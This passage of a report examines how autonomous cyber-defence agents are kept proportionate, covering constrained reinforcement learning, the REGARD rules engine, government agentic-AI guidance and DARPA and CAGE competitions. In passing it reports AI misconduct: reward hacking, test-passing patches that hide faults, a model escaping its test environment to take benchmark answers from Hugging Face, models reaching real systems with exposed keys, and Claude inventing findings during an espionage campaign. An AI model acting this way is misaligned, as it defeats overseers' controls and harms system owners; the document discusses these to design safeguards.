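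In *reinforcement learning*, the agent practises in a simulated network, receives a numerical reward after each action, and learns which sequences of actions earn the most. A designer who wants restraint can subtract a penalty for each disruptive action. Elizabeth Bates and colleagues found in 2023 that training for cyber defence was sensitive to both the absolute and the relative size of penalties. The agent may isolate servers constantly if the penalty is too small, or learn to do nothing if it is too large.

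Agents may also earn a reward in ways that defeat its purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies, gives the example of an agent that must maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. A defensive agent whose only goal is to stop intruders could instead take everything offline.

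Another option is to set a budget for harm separately from the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers this under *safe reinforcement learning*, which requires an agent to respect hard constraints and cost budgets while it maximises reward. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, each action changes the state of the network and produces both a reward and a cost. The agent looks for the strategy that achieves:

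*the highest expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ budget*

One common training method multiplies the harm an agent causes by a penalty weight and subtracts the result from the agent's reward. The weight rises while harm is above a set limit and falls while it is below, so the designer chooses the limit and training finds the weight. A hospital manager can discuss a limit of 5 units of harm per incident more easily than the right penalty weight.

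But a limit on expected cost restricts only the average harm across incidents. An agent that does no harm in 19 incidents and 100 units of harm in the twentieth averages 5 units per incident, so it stays within a limit of 5. The textbook also covers limits on the probability of harm and limits that must hold in every state. A hospital would want the last kind for any action that could kill a patient.

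A *shield* can enforce such limits by checking each action the agent chooses and replacing it if it is unsafe. An *action mask* removes forbidden options before the agent chooses. The protection is as reliable as the list of unsafe actions, whatever the agent has learned. If the shield is absent during training, the agent may learn a plan that the shield later blocks partway through, leaving a server half repaired.

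In 2022, Kim Hammar and Rolf Stadler at KTH in Stockholm treated intrusion response as a question of when to take each of several defensive actions. They showed that the best strategies in their model use thresholds, so the defender acts once the estimated probability of an intrusion is high enough. Their program learned those thresholds in simulation, and they tested it on an emulated network. This supports the idea of a ladder and suggests that a learning agent could set its certainty levels while keeping the ladder readable to people.

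In 2024 they added a constraint on availability. Their system protected a service that ran as several copies on different machines. Local controllers decided when to restore a copy that an intruder might have taken over, and a central controller decided when to add copies to keep the service available. In tests with ten types of intrusion, the system improved availability and cost less to operate than existing systems of the same kind. If the hospital ran three copies of its records server, the agent could isolate one without shutting out the doctors, so isolation would be a mild response instead of a severe one.

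Newer work also combines learning with outside control. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) pairs reinforcement learning with behaviour trees, which are diagrams of conditions and actions that people can inspect. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) uses policy shaping, a family of methods that adjust an agent's choice of actions directly rather than only through the reward.

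Training under constraints makes harmful proposals rarer, but it doesn't rule them out on a network that differs from the simulator. The simulated hospital may leave out a pharmacy that shares a server, or an operation in progress. A learning agent's proposals therefore still need a separate check, as do those of a language model or a cost calculation.

### REGARD, a rules engine for defensive agents

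Panigrahi, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *REGARD*, built a prototype of such a check. The name stands for Rules of Engagement for Automated Cyber Defense, and the system extends NATO's design for a defensive agent. It works between the part of the agent that plans a response and the part that carries it out:

1. The planning component proposes an action and sends the rules engine three facts, namely the action, its source and its target.
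2. The engine compares them with a database of rules that experts in the organisation have written.
3. It passes the action on unchanged, modifies it or replaces it with a refusal.
4. The execution component carries out whatever the engine sends.

Panigrahi and colleagues sort actions into those the agent may take automatically, those that need a person's confirmation, and those it must never take. Each rule specifies a type of source, an action such as "create" or "delete", the part of the system it covers, and whether the result is "allow", "deny" or "allow with log". The planning and execution components cannot reach the interface for editing rules, so the agent has no approved way to loosen its own limits.

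If no rule matches, the engine denies the action. Experts therefore have to write and maintain a rule for every action they want to permit, and a missing rule could stop the agent from blocking a real attacker.

When two rules match the same action, the stricter one applies. In the paper's example, one rule forbids deleting anything under the folder "/users", and another allows deleting "/users/admin". If the agent proposes to delete "/users/admin", both rules match, so the engine blocks the deletion.

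This is a cautious way to settle conflicts, but it makes exceptions awkward. Suppose the hospital forbids isolating any machine in the group "clinical" and later allows the agent to isolate "clinical/training", a practice server with no real patients. The prohibition still applies, so the hospital would have to rewrite the general rule or move the practice server to another group.

### What REGARD's demonstrations show

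The paper works through two cases, a website and a network management system, with two rules each. In the first website example, the planner proposes letting one internet address delete the "/products" page. A rule forbids deletion anywhere on the site, so the engine returns a "404" error, the standard message for a missing page. The other three rules forbid reading the "/admin" folder, connecting to a name server (which translates website names into addresses), and adding firewall rules.

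Panigrahi and colleagues also show the code that handles the name-server case. It takes the proposed connection, finds the matching rule and closes the connection. This shows that developers can insert a check between planning and execution using ordinary software. The rules use the format of YARA, a tool that many security analysts already know from identifying malware.

All four rules are denials, so no example shows the engine allowing a useful defensive action. The program also closes the connection when no rule matches, so the name-server example would have ended the same way without its rule. Like ordinary access control, each example decides whether an address may read or change something. None involves a typical response to an attack, such as isolating a server. The paper does not measure how much time the check adds, how often it blocks a good response, or how well a protected system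 survives an attack.

The category for human confirmation is also incomplete. Panigrahi and colleagues say that administrators could give input through the web interface, but none of the three verdicts in the rule format means "ask a person". A designer would have to add one and decide what happens while the agent waits and if nobody answers.

### What pattern matching cannot express

The engine matches text. It can recognise the word "isolate" and the name of the records server, but most of the ladder's conditions are not in the text of a proposed action. A rule for rung 5 might look like this:

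```
IF   the action is "isolate" and the target is the records server
AND  the probability of a real attack is at least 90%
AND  the expected harm is at most 35 units
AND  cutting the session has failed or would be too slow
AND  an engineer and a senior doctor approved in the last 10 minutes
THEN allow it for 2 hours
ELSE refer the decision to the on-call engineer
```

REGARD's pattern matching could check only the first line. Checking the rest requires a probability, an estimate of harm, records of earlier actions and approvals, and a clock. The format allows an optional "handler", custom code that could make these checks, but the demonstrations don't use one. Most of the enforcement of proportionality would happen in that code.

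Designers must also decide where the handler gets its numbers. If the agent supplies its own probability, an overconfident agent can unlock rung 5 by reporting 95%. An attacker could also unlock it by planting text that influences the agent's reasoning. The engine should at least confirm that independent checks have fired, and read the harm estimate from a table the agent cannot edit.

Pattern matching also checks an action's name, not its effect. If a rule forbids deleting a file, an agent with permission to update files can still replace the contents with a blank page. Denying actions by default helps only until somebody permits updates, which a useful agent may well need.

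Checking actions one at a time can also make a reversible plan irreversible. Suppose the agent plans to save a copy of a suspicious file and then delete the original. If the engine refuses the copy but allows the deletion, the deletion can't be undone. In REGARD, the planner sends its requests without waiting for a reply, so a refusal may arrive too late for it to change the plan. An engine for a response ladder should approve or reject linked steps together.

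Panigrahi and colleagues planned to evaluate rules with a graph neural network, a machine-learning model for connected data. The network might help the engine detect indirect effects, such as which wards depend on a server, but it could also reintroduce the unpredictability that the engine is meant to control. The limit would stay easy to audit if the network only estimated harm and a fixed rule made the final comparison.

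### Permissions that expire and actions that can be undone

A rules engine works only if the agent cannot bypass it. If the agent has the administrator's password for the records server, it can isolate the server without the engine's approval. The engine, or another separate service, should therefore hold the password and use it only for approved actions.

The joint guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand has the most detailed official advice on such permissions. The agencies published it in May 2026, mainly for agents built on language models. It covers such agents in general, not defensive agents in particular, but much of it fits the ladder closely:

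- Organisations should classify an agent's actions by their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility.
- Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. The agencies' examples of costly actions include resetting systems and deleting critical records.
- Agents should have the minimum permissions for the task, and should not be able to change their own permissions.
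- Permission that an agent passes to another agent should have an expiry time and a record of who granted it.

The agencies also warn against checking permission only when an agent starts up, because an attacker can exploit an approval that is no longer valid. In the hospital, a doctor might approve isolation at two in the morning, when no one is in surgery, but by four a surgical team may need the records. The engine should therefore check the approval again just before the agent acts, and the sample rule limits the approval to ten minutes for the same reason.

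The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Approval by several agents is a weaker safeguard if they all use the same model and evidence, since they may miss the same problems.

The agencies' advice that uncertain agents should stop and refer the matter to a person needs changing for a defensive agent. Stopping is usually safe for an agent that processes invoices, but during an intrusion it leaves the attacker free to continue. A better default is for the hospital's agent to maintain the mildest response that its evidence supports, such as a ten-minute block, while it waits for an engineer.

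The agencies also recommend cutting an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. An attacker might provoke odd behaviour to weaken the agent's defence, so the hospital could remove only its access to rungs 4 to 7 and leave it able to pause and cut sessions.

The recommendation that organisations use agentic AI only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks is the hardest to reconcile with autonomous defence, since isolating a records server is sensitive and not low-risk. On a strict reading, the hospital's agent could use perhaps the first three rungs, and only where an interruption would be harmless. The UK's NCSC co-wrote this advice two months before it published the outline of Cyber Shield, whose agents are meant to defend critical sectors. The two positions are compatible if the agents start with scanning and mild blocks and gain stronger powers only after testing. The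 guidance recommends this kind of gradual deployment.

Events over the following months strengthened the case for outside controls. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a test in which OpenAI's models were supposed to solve a cyber security benchmark. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape their test environment, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, to obtain the solution. OpenAI had deliberately run the test without the safeguards that normally restrict such activity. The directorate still expects agents to help defenders greatly, but wants people to approve high-impact actions and to be able to reverse what an agent does where necessary.

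A capable agent might therefore attack its own rules engine if the engine blocked its goal. Most escapes have needed less skill than such an attack would. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. A password that expires after one approved action would block some of these routes, and it takes much less work than building a perfectly secure sandbox.

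In August the NCSC issued interim advice along these lines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. It told organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model, to deny network connections by default where possible, and to make sure they can halt an agent immediately. For rung 7, denying connections is a stronger limit than any rule about foreign servers, because an agent cannot disable the pharmacy's host by mistake if its machine cannot connect to outside addresses.

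Halting the agent does not undo what it has already done. If an engineer presses the stop button after the agent has isolated the records server, the server stays isolated, and the agent is no longer running to reconnect it. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of an Australian government standard, asks for rollback as well as kill switches, so that operators can return to the last known safe state. In the hospital, the timer that ends each action should run outside the agent, on equipment that keeps working when the agent is switched off.

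## What have autonomous cyber competitions shown about restraint?

An escalation ladder and a rules engine set limits in advance, but engineers also need to know how an agent behaves during an attack, when every outage does harm. Competitions are a rough test of this. Organisers award points for stopping attacks and often deduct them for breaking the defended system, so the agents' builders have a reason to program restraint.

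### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Seven machines competed for about ten hours without human help. Each ran its own copies of the same small network services, which contained planted flaws. The machines had to find the flaws, patch their own copies and attack their rivals'. The final had 96 rounds and 82 services, with about 15 in play at a time.

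A service that does nothing is perfectly secure, as Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, point out. They helped to run the contest, and its scoring therefore also measured whether a patched service still worked. In each round, a machine's score for each service was:

*score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation*

- **Availability** ran from 0 to 1. It fell if the service failed functional tests or if a patch added more than about 5% to its running time or memory use.
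- **Security** was 2 if no rival broke into the service and 1 if any rival did.
- **Evaluation** ran from 1 to 2, depending on how many of the six rivals the machine successfully attacked.

Installing a patch also took the service offline for one round, which scored zero. Suppose a service is in play for ten rounds and the machine defending it never attacks anyone:

| Choice | What follows | Total score |
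|---|---|---|
| Leave the flaw | No rival exploits it | 10 × 200 = 2,000 |
| Leave the flaw | A rival exploits it in every round | 10 × 100 = 1,000 |
| Install a perfect patch | One round offline, then full availability | 9 × 200 = 1,800 |
| Install a slow patch | One round offline, then availability of 0.5 | 9 × 100 = 900 |
| Install a patch that breaks the service | Availability of 0 throughout | 0 |

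The slow patch stops every attack but scores lower than leaving the flaw open. Even the perfect patch is worthwhile only if rivals would otherwise exploit the flaw in more than two of the ten rounds.

A break-in halved the score, while an outage reduced it to zero. Penalizing outages more than break-ins would make sense for the hospital's records server during an operation, when doctors need the records more than they need secrecy. It would make much less sense if an intruder stole psychiatric notes, because no later patch can make them private again.

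Slow patches lowered the security firm Trail of Bits' score in the 2015 qualifying round, which used a similar formula. According to the company's *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015), its machine patched 94 of 131 programs, of which 56 kept all their functions and 8 stopped working. The company calculated a score of 106, enough for second place, but the official score was 21.36, which put it ninth when only seven teams could qualify. Its own tests had measured a median increase in processor time of 33% even for its worst patching method, but the official tools measured 76%. DARPA had kept those tools secret to prevent teams from designing patches to fool them.

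A hospital could make the same mistake by measuring harm as server load when doctors care about how long a record takes to open. Its agent would then stay within a limit that did not protect patients.

### When the machines chose to patch

Mayhem, the winner of the Cyber Grand Challenge, generated test cases for each service and ran them against its patches. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018), written by the co-founder of the company that built Mayhem, explains that a patch adding more than 5% overhead might be worse than the flawed original, unless somebody seemed to be attacking. This is the same kind of comparison as the hospital's net benefit score.

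The builders of another finalist, Mechanical Phish, considered whether it should patch every service as soon as it had an acceptable patch, or only the services it had managed to exploit, since rivals would probably find the same flaws. A few hours before the start they chose to patch everything, and the machine came third. Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018) later recalculated its score in *Mechanical Phish*. They found that patching only the exploited services would have earned 271,506 points and first place, while never patching would have earned 267,065 points and second place.

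That choice looks easier in hindsight because rivals exploited only 20 of the 82 services, which nobody could have known beforehand. Price and colleagues conclude that patching only after a successful attack would have scored higher, but that depends on successful attacks doing little lasting harm. A machine that lost half its points in one round could start the next with a patched service, whereas a hospital cannot take back records that an intruder has copied.

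Some machines also left bad patches in place or removed good ones. Price and colleagues describe one that patched only after a break-in but left broken patches in place, because its builders had at the last minute removed the code that reacted to poor availability. Another went back to the original program whenever availability fell, so it sometimes withdrew a good patch because a different service was using up the processor they shared. A rule for moving down a response ladder has the same weakness if the agent cannot tell which of its actions caused a disruption.

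### Did Mayhem win while broken?

Mayhem malfunctioned, but accounts differ on when and for how long. Dark Reading's *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* reports that it crashed more than halfway through the contest. TechBeacon's *DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge recap* reports that it did nothing for most of the last part and then recovered. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues say the failure came in the middle of the contest and stopped Mayhem from finding new ways to attack.

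In *the only winning move*, fuzyll (2016) extracted every machine's score for every round and estimated what an idle machine would have earned. fuzyll writes that Mayhem was inactive for about the last 30 rounds, but the post's table suggests that the trouble began earlier. In each of the last 58 rounds, Mayhem scored no more than the estimate for an idle machine, so its points show no sign of a late recovery.

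By then Mayhem led Xandra, the eventual runner-up, by 8,829 points. Xandra closed the gap by only 823 points over those 58 rounds, so Mayhem won by 8,006. Mayhem had earned its lead by playing well, and kept it because its rivals gained little from continuing to patch and attack. Xandra was a strong defender too. Nguyen-Tuong, Melski and colleagues report in *Xandra* that it ranked first for security and second for availability.

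A machine that did nothing from the start would have come third, with 258,500 points by fuzyll's estimate and 255,678 by Shoshitaishvili and colleagues'. Both figures may be too high. As fuzyll notes, some attacks that would have worked against an idle machine may have failed only because every rival had already patched. Still, the result shows that a defender can easily do more damage than its attackers when few flaws are exploited.

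### Restraint only where it earned points

In the Cyber Grand Challenge, patching could lower a team's score, but attacking carried no penalty. A machine could attack each service of each rival up to ten times a round, and some sent random guesses when they had no working attack. One team's attack code went into an endless loop after it had scored, which used up the victim's processor time and may have slowed unrelated services on the same computer. Price and colleagues did not measure whether this lowered anyone's score.

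Mechanical Phish's patches contained an instruction meant to freeze the tools that rivals used to study them. The instruction froze an unintended target, the organisers' display system. The scoring formula did not count that kind of damage.

Uncertainty about penalties also discouraged most machines from filtering incoming traffic, a fairly mild measure much like a hospital's agent might take in blocking a connection. Some teams told the organisers afterwards that they could not predict how large the penalty for the resulting delay would be. A designer who wants an agent to prefer mild responses therefore has to make the penalties for them predictable as well as low.

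### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025 and gave teams access to large language models. In the final, seven systems searched real open-source programs for planted flaws and wrote patches. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, report that the systems ran for about 143 hours and that each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models.

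DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the corrected results. Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, taking an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. They also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these at the time, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25.

The average cost was about $152 per successful task, but DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts as a task any proof that a flaw exists, patch, correct assessment of a bug report, or correct grouping of these. The teams spent $359,000, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 patched flaws, though much of that money went to several teams working on the same flaw.

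The systems handed their patches to the organisers instead of installing them on a running service, so a bad patch lost them points but could not cause an outage. A correct patch earned up to 6 points and a proof up to 2. Both were worth less the later they were submitted, down to half their full value. The organisers multiplied the total for each program by an accuracy factor. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's report, adds that submitting several patches for the same underlying flaw also counted against a team.

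According to Zhang and colleagues, a system lost almost nothing if 90% of its submissions were right, 6% of its points if half were right, and 13% if 40% were. Those figures fit the formula:

*accuracy factor = 1 − (1 − r)⁴*

where *r* is the share of submissions that were right. The penalty is mild at first. Suppose a system has one correct patch worth 6 points and is considering a second patch for another suspected flaw. If the second is right, it gains 6 points. If it is wrong, accuracy falls to 50% and the system loses about 0.4. Leaving aside the other rules, submitting is worthwhile if the patch has more than about a 6% chance of being right. The hospital's ladder, by contrast, requires 95% certainty before the agent deletes a file.

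Even so, the penalty changed the final ranking. The table uses figures from Zhang and colleagues for the top five teams:

| Team | Correct patches | Points lost to inaccuracy | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 83.8% | 0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 79.2% | 0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 31.7% | 16.3 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 23.3% | 13.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 100% | 0.1 | 135.9 |

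Without the penalties, Theori would have come second and won $3 million instead of $1.5 million. But accuracy alone was not enough to win. Shellphish, the group behind Mechanical Phish, submitted no wrong patches but came fifth, partly because its system had technical faults. Zhang and colleagues think reliability explains most of the differences between the teams' scores.

The penalties led some teams to demand more evidence for riskier submissions. Three systems could write a patch for a suspected flaw without first proving that it existed, but all three delayed these patches and limited how many they submitted. Theori's waited at least 45 minutes and also required a good record with earlier patches, while Fuzzing Brain's waited until half the time had passed. The teams gave up some points for speed to improve their chance of being right.

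### Patches that pass every test

According to *PatchIsland* (2026), the organisers checked patches by hand after the contest because a patch can stop a known attack and pass the program's tests but still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens by giving the planted flaws to two simpler patching agents, one of them Anthropic's Claude Code. Of the patches that passed every automatic check, experts judged 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of the other agent's to be wrong.

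Some of these patches hid the symptom without correcting the cause. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, for example, the agent might set an arbitrary limit on repetitions. Other patches changed what the program did. One patch to an image library stopped a crash but gave the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. A similar fault in software that displays medical scans could pass every automatic test and still mislead a doctor.

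These experiments used models from 2025, and newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. The more accurate contest systems reduced these mistakes by testing each patch against several attacks, running the patched program on many random inputs, or asking a model to criticise the patch. A defensive agent could do the same before changing a live system, but the checks take time.

### What people have adopted

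DARPA released the systems as open-source software and set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used them on important real-world software. By March 2026, the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Linux and Android, and earned $830,000 of that money, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Operators of critical infrastructure have been slower to take part, and Theori told the outlet that it had signed agreements with fewer than five. Some did not understand how the systems would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were sufficient, and others could not get permission. Trail of Bits has had more success working with the US health department to find and fix flaws in medical devices. Zhang and colleagues add that the contest systems were built for large cloud budgets, which makes them too expensive for many small software projects.

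Most of this work involves finding flaws and offering fixes to the software's maintainers, who can reject a bad patch. The results are good evidence that the technology is useful, but they only weakly support the claim that an agent could safely install its own patches on a hospital server at night.

### The CAGE challenges

The CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) challenges are closer to the hospital's problem because the agents defend a whole network against an intruder who is already inside. A "gym" is a simulator in which learning agents practise. Defence researchers from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States launched the series in 2021.

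In the second challenge, held in 2022, an agent protected 13 simulated computers. At each step it could examine a machine, remove a hostile program, restore the machine from a clean copy or set up a decoy. If the intruder had already gained administrator rights, removal failed and the agent had to restore the machine.

Every score was negative, and the agent tried to lose as few points as possible. It lost 0.1 points for each step in which the intruder had administrator rights on an ordinary office computer, or 1 point if the machine was an important server. It lost a further 10 points if the intruder disrupted the main operational server. It also lost 1 point each time it restored a machine, because restoring interrupted people's work.

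Restoring an office computer was therefore worthwhile only if the intruder would otherwise have kept it for more than ten steps or used it to reach something more valuable. An agent could justify restoring an important server much sooner. Decoys carried no penalty, and the strongest agents used them heavily. The agents learned this simple form of restraint from the penalty assigned to each action. But the penalty for restoring a machine was the same whether it was idle or somebody urgently needed it.

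The fourth challenge, in 2024, added simulated users. Five agents each guarded part of a network and could also block traffic between its zones. They lost points when users could not do their work or reach a service, and how many they lost depended on the zone and the stage of a military mission. Restoring a computer or blocking a zone could therefore lose them few points at one stage and many at another, just as isolating the hospital's records server would do more harm during surgery than before it.

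Learning agents did well in these contests. A team from Cardiff University won the second challenge with one, and Melody Wolk and colleagues came second with a group of them that made decisions together. When Wolk and colleagues then changed the network, all their agents performed worse, by an amount that depended on the change. The agents also did worse against an unfamiliar attacker, even though its strategy was less efficient than those they had trained against.

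One cause is that many agents learn from a fixed list of computers, so adding or moving a machine changes what each entry means. In 2025, Isaiah King, Benjamin Bowman and Howie Huang represented the network as a graph of machines and their connections. Their agents could defend simulated networks they had never seen, and outperformed earlier methods by a wide margin. However, real networks have faults that the simulator's designers did not include. Restoring a machine takes one step in the second challenge, while a hospital's backup may take hours to load or turn out to be damaged.

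A 2023 study by CSET (a research centre at Georgetown University) and Britain's Alan Turing Institute found that nobody had yet deployed an autonomous defence system of this kind in real operations. It listed the ability to work outside the training environment among the main requirements. In 2026, Dotterrer and colleagues still described unfamiliar networks as a weakness of learning agents. They made a similar criticism of the 2016 machines, whose methods depended heavily on the contest's own software format.

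### AI teams that attack and defend at once

Language models have also competed in the older style of contest, in which each side defends its own machine while attacking the other's. *Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs* (2025), by Francesco Balassone, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, reports on 23 such matches between two teams of AI agents. The defending agents patched a flaw in 54.3% of cases, while the attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3%.

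Defence's apparent advantage disappears when the defender also has to keep its service running. Defenders met that condition in only 23.9% of cases, and kept every intruder out as well in only 15.2%. More than half of the apparent successes therefore failed the availability test. The sample is small and the models are from 2025, but the result shows how much a defender's success rate depends on whether disruption counts as failure.

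A follow-up led by Mayoral-Vilches in January 2026, *A Game-Theoretic AI for Guiding Attack and Defense*, gave a team's attackers and defenders a shared analysis of the likely routes of attack. That team won about twice as often as it lost against agents without the analysis, and did even better against a team whose attackers and defenders had separate analyses. A hospital could apply this idea by having a friendly agent attack a copy of its own network, as Cyber Shield's red agents are meant to do for the systems they test. In the contest, though, the attackers also tried to break into the other side's machine, which a real hospital has no right to do.

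### What the contests left out

Almost none of these contests included bystanders. The simulated users in CAGE come closest, but they belong to the defended network. No contest deducted points for taking down an uninvolved business, such as a pharmacy, hosted on the attacker's server, so the agents had no reason to spare outsiders.

The attacker's identity also hardly mattered in these competitions. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a referee relayed the attacks and mixed them with its own test traffic. A machine therefore had to work out whether traffic was hostile, but it did not need to know who had sent it, because all six rivals were legitimate targets and none had hijacked an innocent company's machine. In CAGE, the organisers supplied every intruder.

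The organisers in Las Vegas also allowed agents to break into rivals' computers and awarded points for it, so there was no risk of prosecution. The agents did not have to ask an owner for consent, establish that a state was responsible for an attack, or refer a decision to an official who might refuse.

Opponents could retaliate only within the game. A machine that attacked a rival in 2016 had some reason for caution, because the rival might copy its method from the network traffic and use it against the attacker. But unlike a government whose server has been disabled, the rival could not attack a different target, call on an ally or continue after the last round.

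Organisers could safely add some of these conditions. They could put an unrelated service on the machine that relays an attack, forge evidence that points to an innocent team, and require approval from a simulated foreign owner. Retaliation would be harder to reproduce because the organisers would have to decide how a government might react, and the agents would learn whatever reaction the organisers chose.

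## Does the speed of attacks require removing people from decisions?

The machines in DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge had to make every decision themselves because nobody could step in. If a hospital has an on-call engineer, whether its agent should wait for the engineer depends on how much damage the attacker can do in the meantime and whether the engineer is likely to notice something the agent has missed.

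### How quickly do attackers move?

Security firms measure *breakout time*, the time between an intruder's first access to a network and their first move to another machine. CrowdStrike put the average for criminal intrusions at 48 minutes in 2024 and 29 minutes in 2025, when the fastest took 27 seconds. Stealing data usually takes longer. Palo Alto Networks reported that in the fastest quarter of its 2024 cases, intruders took data within about five hours of getting in. A year later the figure was 72 minutes.

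Both companies sell automatic responses, so they have an interest in the conclusion that people are too slow. So does Zscaler, another security company. *Zscaler Finds Critical AI Security Gaps Across Enterprises* (Underhill, 2026) reports Zscaler's finding that advanced AI models exploited weaknesses in companies' systems in as little as 16 minutes. That is the fastest case, so it is weak evidence of how long a typical attack takes.

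An engineer who answers within 15 minutes would be in time for the average breakout but far too late for the fastest. But breakout time starts when the intruder gets in, which the defender may not notice right away. Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, found that the median intruder in its 2024 cases went unnoticed for 11 days. In a case like that, skipping a 15-minute approval would barely shorten the intrusion, and the hospital would gain much more from better detection.

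It is also unclear how much AI has sped up real attacks. Chris Anley, chief scientist of the security firm NCC Group, wrote in February that the firm's incident responders were seeing little evidence of AI coordinating and carrying out attacks, though he expected this to change (NCC Group's *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). In June, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. By late September, Martin reported, nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record number of patches software makers had issued since the warning.

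### The campaign of September 2025

The best-known exception is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. The company attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Anthropic's model Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and sent thousands of requests, often several per second.

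Dotterrer and colleagues go somewhat beyond the evidence when they call this the first documented autonomous cyber attack and conclude that defenders must now react at the speed at which a language model produces text. By Anthropic's account, people still made about four to six important decisions in each operation, such as whether to move to a more intrusive stage and which data to take. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its work.

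The attackers therefore kept people in charge of the decisions where a mistake would harm them most, and automated the rest. A defender could do the same. The campaign shows that one small group can now attack many organisations at once, so defenders have more alarms to review even if no single attack is faster.

### The test in December 2026

The strongest evidence of what AI attackers can do comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, covers AISI's hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy. The models had to find their own way in, whereas earlier networks in the series contained a planted one.

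OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's most sensitive section in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 completed attempts. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports median run times of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026).

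Several conditions affect what these times mean for a defender:

- Nobody was defending the network. It had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI was responding to alerts.
- AISI tested the models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use.
- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, much as if an attacker already had a foothold.
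- One Windows security feature was off, and the machines had no patches from September 2026 or later.
- The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and the models had no internet access.

The absence of defenders matters most here. In its April report on an easier network, AISI noted that the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. An intruder can work faster without having to hide, and a defender who cut off the first suspicious session might have added hours to a run or ended it. But AISI regards the December results as a minimum, since larger budgets or human guidance might have improved them.

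The median run lasted 15.4 hours, long enough for an engineer to make about 60 decisions at 15 minutes each. But the engineer may have much less time than that, because a harmful step may take only seconds and the defender may notice nothing until the last step. A model that has found a way into one network might also get into a similar one much faster. The test is good evidence that a skilled attack now needs fewer skilled people, but much weaker evidence that defenders have only seconds to respond.

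### What does waiting cost?

There are few reliable figures for how long people take to review a defensive action. CrowdStrike has long advised companies to aim for one minute to detect an intrusion, ten to investigate it and sixty to contain it. In a survey it commissioned in 2019, companies estimated that the whole process took them 162 hours on average. That figure is old, based on guesses, and includes the time needed to notice the attack.

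The table uses invented times for decisions inside the hospital. The times for action abroad reflect the FBI's clean-ups and the public attributions of past attacks.

| Action | Who decides, and how long it may take | What the wait costs | Can anyone undo a hasty mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the session | The on-call engineer, 15 minutes | About half the average breakout time | Yes, within minutes |
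| Isolate the records server | The engineer and a senior doctor, 30 minutes | All of the average breakout time | The isolation, yes, but not harm to a patient treated without records |
| Delete a file | The engineer, 15 minutes | Little, if the agent has already stopped the program | Only from a saved copy |
| Disable the foreign server | Its owner, or police with legal authority, days to weeks | Little that the hospital could not prevent on its own network | Partly, though a pharmacy customer may have missed a dose |
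| Take a countermeasure | A government, weeks to years if it must first attribute the attack | The attack has probably ended by then | The measure, perhaps, but not the other state's reaction |

The earlier harm figures allow a rough comparison between cutting the session at once and waiting for the engineer. Suppose an attack does its 100 units of damage evenly over an hour, and the engineer answers after 15 minutes. The attack does 25 units of damage during the wait, and cutting the session at once prevents half of that, or 12.5 units. If the traffic is only the contractor's backup, the engineer restores the session after 15 minutes. At 1 unit of harm per hour, that delay does 0.25 units of harm.

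Even if the agent is only 20% sure of an attack, cutting the session before asking the engineer prevents 2.5 units of harm on average (0.2 × 12.5) and causes 0.2 (0.8 × 0.25), so the agent should cut it first. The case for this is even stronger if the attack takes ten minutes instead of an hour, because all the damage happens before the engineer answers.

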